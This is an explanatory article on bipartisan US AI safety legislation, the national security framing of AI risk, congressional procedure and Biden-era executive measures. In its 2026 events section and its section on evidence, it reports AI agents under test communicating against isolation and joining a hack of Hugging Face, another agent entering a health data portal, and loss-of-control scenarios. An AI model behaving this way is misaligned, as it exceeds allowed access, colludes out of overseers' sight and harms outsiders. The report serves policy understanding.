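# Bipartisan support for AI safety legislation and the national security framing of AI risk in US politics

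## How Congress and the president make AI policy

Since about 2018, politicians in both major US parties have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible threat to national security, and Democrats and Republicans have sponsored bills together to limit it. They disagree about how to respond. Some want the government to test or restrict the most capable models. Others want the United States to develop AI faster than China, with few new rules. A third group wants to make companies accountable to the public through liability and mandatory duties. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no general law on the safety of these models, partly because of politicians' views on AI and partly because of congressional procedures that apply to every subject.

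AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much AI legislation concerns other things. In its March 2026 legislative framework, for instance, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as from a biological weapon built with AI assistance or an attack on the power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it.

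### The AI events of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported on how well a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

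On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. President Donald Trump dismissed the calls on 14 September. He described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

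### Statutes, orders, rules and voluntary agreements

Federal AI policy can take several legal forms, and for anyone who wants a policy to last, the main difference is who can undo it.

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass in identical text and the president then signs. A bill can also become law without the president's signature or over a veto. A new president cannot revoke a statute. Undoing one takes another statute, passed the same way, or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional. But a president who dislikes a statute can enforce it weakly, so it may have little effect even while it remains law.

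An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated to him. A president can issue an order quickly because he need not wait for Congress or an agency, and a later president can generally revoke it just as easily. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives an example. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's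 in 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of the new president's inauguration.

An agency rule, or regulation, is a binding requirement that a federal agency issues under authority Congress gave it by statute. The agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and give its reasons, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency skips those steps or goes beyond the statute. An administration usually has to go through the same steps to repeal a rule, so rules tend to last longer than orders. Congress can also overturn a rule by passing a law. Without a statute on the safety of frontier models, however, an agency has little legal basis for a rule on the subject.

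In September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes its main content as voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Because a voluntary agreement is not legally binding, any of the companies can stop complying at any time, and a later president can drop the accord without having to formally revoke it.

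A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Congress can write a preemption clause broadly, so that states may not regulate the subject at all, or narrowly, so that they may add stricter rules. A broad clause combined with weak federal requirements could leave companies with fewer duties than before, so a legislator may favour federal AI rules and still vote against a bill containing them. AP found that, as of December 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal AI restrictions should preempt state ones.

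### From bill to law

Most of what follows is standard procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out in detail. A new bill normally goes to a committee that specialises in its subject. The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills the committee considers. A bill that the chair favours goes to a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on changes and then decide by majority vote whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to approve the bill. Even an approved bill may never come to a vote in the full chamber, and if it has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, its sponsors have to start again.

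In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what happens next. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting to agree. The House considers most bills this way. For a more contested bill, the leaders can have the House set special terms of debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority to pass.

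The Senate works differently because its rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on most questions. Senators who oppose a bill can therefore filibuster it, preventing a vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. The Senate can stop a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. Cloture on a bill takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of its 100 members. The final vote on the bill needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters usually doesn't reach a final vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills are open to at least two filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and one on the bill itself. After each successful cloture vote, up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow.

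Since one party seldom holds the 60 Senate seats needed to overcome it, the filibuster "forces some amount of bipartisan legislating", according to KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026). Budget measures can avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Senate rules restrict reconciliation to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so a requirement to test frontier models would be hard to pass that way.

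The threshold is also only a Senate rule, and a majority could abolish it on a party-line vote. In early 2026 Trump pressed Senate Republicans to do so to pass a bill on proof of citizenship in elections. Majority Leader John Thune replied that he did not have the votes within his own party, according to AP's *Thune says Senate to consider voting bill but pushes back on demands* (2026). Senators hesitate partly because they expect to be in the minority again. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a similar split among the Democrats who take over the chamber in January 2027. Chuck Schumer, whom they chose on 1 December to lead the new majority, said that discussions about the filibuster would begin "very soon", according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*.

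The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, without cloture. A senator, usually the majority leader, asks that the Senate take up or pass a bill, and the request succeeds unless someone objects. A senator who intends to object can tell party leaders beforehand, which is called a hold. The majority leader doesn't have to respect a hold. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* explains that leaders usually do, because ignoring one could provoke a filibuster and use up scarce floor time. One senator therefore cannot permanently stop a bill that 60 others support and the majority leader badly wants, but can stop a bill of middling priority if the leader doesn't want to spend several days on it.

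A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. Overrides are rare, so the threat of a veto shapes bills long before they reach the president's desk. Trump has been open about using the threat this way. Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that in November 2026 he predicted he would veto bill after bill until Democrats began to accept his conditions.

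Because a separate AI bill faces these obstacles, its supporters often try to attach it to legislation that Congress feels obliged to pass. The most dependable example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Congress has enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years, through 2025, and many policymakers see it as a vehicle for other matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages. An AI provision in such a bill does not need its own place on the Senate's schedule, and a president who objects to it must either accept it or veto the whole defence bill. But leaders and committee negotiators can drop the provision late in the process, often without a recorded vote on it.

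The NDAA often passes in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in early January. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats can still vote then, and sponsors know that unfinished bills are about to lapse. President Joe Biden signed the fiscal 2025 act on 23 December 2024, seven weeks after his party lost the election (Congressional Research Service, *FY2025 NDAA*, 2025).

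### Party control from 2021 to January 2027

A new Congress begins in early January of each odd-numbered year, and a new president takes office on 20 January after a presidential election.

| Period | White House | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Biden, Democrat | Democratic | Democratic (50–50, with the vice president breaking ties) |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Biden, Democrat | Republican | Democratic |
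| January 2025 to January 2027 | Trump, Republican | Republican | Republican (53 seats) |
| From January 2027 | Trump, Republican | Democratic | Democratic (56 seats) |

Each party controlled the White House and both chambers for one of these two-year periods, but neither came near 60 senators, so an ordinary AI safety statute would have needed votes from the minority party throughout. The majority still matters a great deal because it chooses the committee chairs and sets the agenda. During their two years in charge, Republican leaders said that AI should be a priority but, according to AP, focused more on supporting innovation than on safeguards. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will choose which AI bills get a markup. With all 56 of their senators, they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster and, if every senator votes, eleven to override a veto. An override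 also requires two-thirds of the House.

### What "bipartisan" means

Politicians and journalists use "bipartisan" for at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A bill is most often called "bipartisan" when members of both parties sponsor it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July 2026, is bipartisan in this sense. Sponsors collect names from both parties to show that an idea has support, but signing on requires little of a member and does not oblige any committee chair to act.

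Votes are better evidence of bipartisan support, provided that a large share of each party votes yes, not just one or two members. A House bill that passes under suspension of the rules has normally drawn votes from both parties, because suspension requires a two-thirds majority and neither party holds two-thirds of the seats. Passage by unanimous consent in the Senate shows only that no senator objected strongly enough to stop the bill.

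A measure can also have the backing of both parties' leaders, who decide what reaches the floor and advise their members how to vote. And it can have the backing of voters, meaning that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans tell pollsters they support it. Voters may agree on a measure for years without Congress voting on it.

A bill can have a sponsor from each party without being bipartisan in any other sense. Suppose that in 2027 a Democratic senator and a Republican senator introduce a bill requiring AI companies to report serious accidents to the Commerce Department, and their press release calls it bipartisan. Schumer brings it to the floor, but the Republican leader opposes it as a burden on American companies. All 56 Democrats vote for cloture, but the sponsor is the only Republican who does, so the bill fails with 57 of the 60 votes it needs. A poll the same week finds that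 75% of Democratic voters and 40% of Republican voters support the bill.

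## How AI risk became a national security matter, 2018 to 2024

American politicians who use the national security framing describe AI risk as a threat to the country's security, and so as a task for defence, intelligence and export control bodies. They have used it for two different ideas. One is that AI is dangerous and should be contained, because terrorists, hostile governments or the systems themselves could cause enormous harm. The other is that the United States should have better AI than China, because the country with the best AI will be stronger than its rivals. Many politicians hold both views.

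At first, the goals of containing dangerous AI and beating China in AI hardly conflicted. Officials worried about AI belonging to foreign governments and criminals, and building better American AI looked like a good defence against it. From 2023, officials also worried about the models that American companies were building. Containing that danger meant imposing obligations on the companies they were relying on to beat China.

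### From economic policy to the defence bill

Congress's first organised interest in AI was mostly economic. In May 2017 John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched a House AI caucus, an informal group of members with no power over bills. It aimed to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI, according to *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, from Delaney's office. Delaney and Olson's FUTURE of AI Act, a bill from the same year, would have created a federal advisory committee on AI's economic opportunities and effects, according to the Congressional AI Caucus's *Our Mission*.

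People were already warning that AI could be catastrophic, and the caucus tended to push back against those warnings. In July 2017, Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. NPR's *Lawmakers* (2017) presented the caucus as a counter to such warnings, and Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) described its main mission as showing lawmakers that the technology "isn't evil".

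Security became the main subject through the yearly defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which President Trump signed in August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to consider how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* notes that the commission also studied risks, but Congress had asked mainly for ways to develop AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair.

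Senators formed their own AI caucus in March 2019. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, announced it in an Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, according to his office's *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019). FedScoop's *Senate's new AI caucus will work toward 'responsible policy'* lists three Democrats and three Republicans as members. One of the Republicans, Rob Portman of Ohio, called AI "a mix of promise and pitfall".

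The caucus soon tried to pass AI legislation through the defence bill. Heinrich, Portman and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed spending $2.2 billion over five years on a national AI strategy and an AI-ready workforce. They filed the text of their bill as an amendment to the fiscal 2020 NDAA, according to *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*, from Heinrich's office. The amendment failed, but a version became law in the next year's NDAA. The caucus counts 15 of its bills as enacted since 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, also from Heinrich's office. Sponsors could use the NDAA to pass research and funding proposals because they could present AI as a defence need. These early measures gave the government no power to inspect or restrict a private company's models.

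The commission published its final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that adversaries were already using AI for disinformation, and that states, criminals and terrorists would use it for cyberattacks and combine it with commercial drones to make weapons. They wrote that the United States had to win the AI competition with China, which they considered an equal in many areas and ahead in some applications. They wanted $40 billion for AI research and development, perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, and a new White House council on technological competitiveness.

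Schmidt and Work proposed more American AI as the answer to both the danger and the competition. They argued that the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without "ubiquitous AI capabilities" of its own. That reasoning is fairly convincing when the threat is an enemy's drone or hacking tool, but less so when the threat is an accident with an American company's own model, a case the letter does not discuss.

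The commission did see that military AI could be dangerous in American hands too. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) reported its concern that AI could escalate conflicts, while describing its work as a drive to secure US leadership. Heinrich and Portman then announced two bills that combined these interests. According to *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, from Heinrich's office, the bills aimed to carry out the commission's recommendations on preparing the government to use AI and to support long-term research on AI ethics and safety.

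### The hearings and forums of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, members of Congress began asking what such systems might soon be able to do and whether their developers could control them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a sufficiently powerful AI without proper safeguards might threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, told the same committee that loss of control could become possible in as little as a few years. He said an AI system might receive a goal that implied keeping itself running. If the goal was badly specified, a powerful enough system could exploit the flaw, with severe consequences.

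*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes both statements. The collection shows that witnesses could describe a catastrophe that didn't involve a foreign enemy. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so we can't tell from their collection how common such views were in Congress. Some members did take the possibility seriously, including Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

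In September 2023, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security". Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Mitt Romney of Utah was its senior Republican. Witnesses testified that advanced models could help create extreme security risks and that the government might lack the legal authority to respond, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The testimony about legal authority gave the two senators a reason to write a new law, and both later sponsored the bill.

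Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to prepare the whole chamber for legislation by holding nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. In these closed meetings, senators heard from company executives, researchers and advocates. The last two forums took place on the same day, one on risk and "doomsday scenarios" and the other on national security, so the organisers still treated these as separate subjects. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, submitted a written statement to one of the forums. MIRI (2024) later summarised his message as a warning of a significant chance of existential risk unless developers handled such systems with extreme care.

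The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, written by two Democrats, Schumer and Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana (Heinrich's office, *Heinrich, Schumer, Rounds, Young to Host Press Conference*). The senators endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development, a target they took from the NSCAI. They left limits on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most intellectual work, for later study. They asked Senate committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy.

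In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise Schumer's closed meetings on AI. They lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for public participation in AI policy, and they had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. They object that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the public and the press could not check the executives' claims. They also argue that the resulting report contained little about guardrails and that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. Schumer blamed the failure on Republicans leaving the negotiations. Both explanations could be partly right, and it is hard to know whether open hearings would have changed any votes.

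### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 without waiting for the Senate to act. The order covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, among other subjects, but its main duties for AI developers rested on a national defence law.

No statute allowed Biden to inspect AI models, so he used the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for the reporting duty in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could steer industry towards military needs. It also allows the government to collect information from companies about their ability to supply what national defence requires, and its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The order therefore presents the reporting duty as a way to ensure "the continuous availability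 of safe, reliable, and effective AI". On this reasoning, the government cannot count on AI for defence unless it knows whether the models are safe and whether someone could steal them.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found it odd that Biden relied on a Cold War defence law for testing and reporting when concerns about societal harms, such as discrimination and job losses, had driven the order. The criticism fits the order as a whole better than it fits the reporting duty, which was mostly about weapons, hacking, theft and loss of control. It does point to a real limit in the law, which let Biden demand information but gave him no obvious way to make developers get permission before they released a model.

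The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were models that developers had trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. They also had to be very good at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they became so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
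- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception.

Biden's legal definition of a security risk listed loss of control as its last example, alongside weapons and hacking. Bengio had described loss of control to the Senate three months earlier. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities, since someone might remove the safeguards.

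Companies developing such a model, or showing that they intended to, had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) and how they guarded the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous behaviour, and what they had done to reduce risks. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department, issued guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies did not have to run these tests, and they could still release a model with alarming results.

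"Serious risk" is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so Biden added temporary thresholds based on computing power. These would apply until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which covered specialised biology models that are usually much smaller than general ones. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

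Suppose a company connects 100,000 chips in one data centre, and each can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 10^20 operations per second, so the company has to report it. At that speed, a training run would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data. If the company gets 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, a 90-day training run uses about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The run passes the threshold on the 29th day, but the company has to report long before then because the duty covers planned training.

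The two kinds of threshold could apply separately. With a fifth as many chips, the company would not have to report its cluster, but a training run of about 145 days at the same efficiency would still use more than 10^26 operations. If the company used the full cluster to train a model on DNA sequences, it would cross the biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model can stay under a threshold based on it. The measure is still useful because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

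Biden used a different power, emergency economic law, to cover foreign users of American computing. He could do so because presidents had already declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to verify their customers' identities. In his message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*, U.S. House of Representatives), Biden called the cyber threat "unusual and extraordinary", the standard that emergency law sets. These measures again fit both ideas of security because they applied to foreigners using American hardware.

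In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring AI developers to report regularly, but did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it within NIST. The institute's job was to develop tests for advanced models and give developers guidance on reducing risks. NIST writes standards and does not regulate companies, so the institute could not demand access to a model or delay a release. It relied instead on agreements like those it reached in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after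 release.

The announcement coincided with a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. There, the United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed that the most advanced AI poses particular safety risks, including from misuse and problems of control. The institute later planned an international network to develop the science of AI safety, but Wasil and Durgin point out that China was not part of the agreement to set up such a network. American officials were thus willing to tell China they shared its concern about dangerous AI, but they built testing partnerships with other countries.

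In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### A licence for frontier models

In April 2024 four senators proposed going much further than Biden's order. Two were Republicans, Romney and Jerry Moran of Kansas. The others were Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Their letter to the four colleagues drafting the coming roadmap outlined federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

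The full text is in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The senators took the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. A model above it would count only if it was general-purpose or if its developer intended it for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. They wanted oversight at three stages:

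- **Hardware.** Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use, and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
- **Development.** A developer would notify the government before it began training, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft.
- **Release.** The developer would have to pass an evaluation and get a licence. The government could allow anyone to download a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

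They left open who would run the system. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

Biden could not have created this licence under the power he had used to require reporting, so it needed a statute. The senators used security language to argue for one. They said the proposal would apply only to models that did not exist yet.

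The senators also narrowed the range of risks. Biden's order had covered models that might escape human control, but all four threats in the senators' framework involve people misusing AI. MIRI welcomed the proposal in *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) and asked the senators to include the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems. It argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them meant well. The senators may have found misuse easier to present as a security problem because it involves an enemy and a weapon, and the government already has agencies that deal with both. A company could lose control of its own model without any enemy being involved.

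The senators' statements treated security as both protection from AI's risks and an advantage over adversaries. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney warned of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large". Moran said the aim was to reduce the risks while letting American innovators keep an edge over the country's adversaries. The four senators did not explain what should happen if a licence delayed an American model that China was close to matching.

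### The final months of 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which his 2023 executive order had called for. Like an executive order, it instructed federal agencies and rested on the president's authority over them, so it could not oblige companies to do anything. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of private companies' models, and told it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The National Security Agency was to test models for cyber threats, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological ones, including through classified work that the institute could not easily do.

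In the same memorandum, Biden told agencies to help keep the United States ahead in AI by attracting foreign experts, making it easier to build computing facilities, adopting AI faster for security work, and protecting American developers from foreign spies. A companion document set limits on the government's own use of AI. For instance, agencies could not remove human involvement from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden treated safety and leadership as compatible, reasoning that agencies would adopt AI faster if they could trust it.

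The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body whose members are appointed by the leaders of both parties, drew a different conclusion a month later, in November. It recommended that Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defence contracts, so that those orders would be filled ahead of others. The rating system rests on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to gather information about AI developers' work and the commission wanted to use to speed that work up.

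People who want the United States to race to develop AI and people who want to restrain it both often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz notes that policy proposals have used both the Manhattan Project and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as models. Critics of the comparison say AI is different because it is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop it, and it is hard to detect. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, because even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can teach something. But nuclear history alone cannot settle whether to race or restrain, since the United States both raced to build nuclear weapons and supported limits on them.

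A House task force on AI published its own report in December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had set up the task force with 12 members from each party, chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The members preferred to address AI step by step and sector by sector, through agencies that already knew each field, and they did not propose a licence for frontier models. Their chapter on national security dealt mostly with the military's use of AI, rivals' adoption of it, and congressional oversight.

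On 19 December, two days after the House report, Romney and his three partners turned their framework into a bill, with Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act would establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, run by an under secretary with national security experience. Developers would have to evaluate a frontier model before releasing it and send the office the results. The office would have up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

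Under the sponsors' plan, the office would first estimate how easily a person could create one of these threats without a frontier model, then assess how much the model raised that risk. The office could not require tests for any other danger, so loss of control was again outside its main powers. It would, however, have to study and report on new and unforeseen risks.

In the bill's opening section, the sponsors wrote that the government should address extreme risks from AI and ensure that American companies kept an advantage over foreign adversaries. They sent the bill to the Commerce Committee two weeks before the end of that Congress, and it lapsed without a vote. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate at the same time.

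## The argument that national security requires limits on frontier AI

The safeguards position is the view that national security requires government limits on, or tests of, frontier models. Mitt Romney and his four co-sponsors took it when they introduced their bill in December 2024. People who hold it usually rely on five claims:

- Frontier models can help attackers make biological weapons or break into computer networks.
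- Spies or criminals can steal a model's weights and then run it without the developer's safeguards.
- Developers may lose control of their own systems.
- A company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the cost of any harm, so it takes more risk than the public would accept.
- Only the government has the classified knowledge and the legal authority to test for these dangers properly.

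These claims support different laws. If theft is the main problem, Congress could require companies to secure their model weights and impose no other limits. A government review before release, like the one in Romney's bill, makes sense only if companies can't be trusted to judge the risk themselves and officials would judge it better.

### A strategy borrowed from the Cold War

The best-known security case for limits is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They warn that the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists would lower barriers for rogue actors" to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, they want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they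 track uranium, and to protect model weights from theft. They also want developers to build in safeguards that stop terrorists from using the models.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry about rival governments. If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work), it would expect the United States either to dominate China or to lose control of the system, and might sabotage the project to prevent both. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think the threat of sabotage can deter both countries from a sudden bid for dominance. They therefore reject the kind of Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Commission had recommended four months earlier. The deterrent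 depends on each country being able to see how far the other has got, because a government that thought it could hide its project would have less reason to hold back.

In 2021 Schmidt wanted the United States to respond to AI threats by developing more AI. He and his co-authors still wanted that in 2025, but they now also considered some American AI projects dangerous.

### The evidence for the five claims

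The evidence that models help attackers is stronger for hacking than for biology. In April 2025 Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. But answering questions is easier than making a virus. In a randomised trial reported by the research group Active Site in February 2026, novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 did not complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices who had only the internet. Later models are more capable, so the result may not hold for them.

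Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software weaknesses that people had missed for decades. According to *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026), the model weakened the Trump administration's commitment to its hands-off approach and prompted discussions about heavier government involvement.

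Most public evidence on theft concerns secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit. Weights are also files on company computers, so an employee with access might be able to copy them too.

Loss of control was hypothetical when Yoshua Bengio described it to the Senate in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions another OpenAI agent that got into a data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. The federation sees the two incidents as a glimpse of what such agents could mean for critical infrastructure and financial systems. Both incidents show agents harming outsiders in ways their developer had not intended,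 though neither shows that a developer could permanently lose control of a system.

The claim about costs is mainly an economic argument. In an example with invented numbers, a company worth $500 billion could delay a model for three months to fix a flaw, at a cost of $5 billion. Without the delay, there is a 0.1% chance that the flaw contributes to a pandemic costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and it saves money by releasing the model now. Making the company legally liable for all the damage would not fix this, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid. The argument is weaker for harms small enough for a company to pay for.

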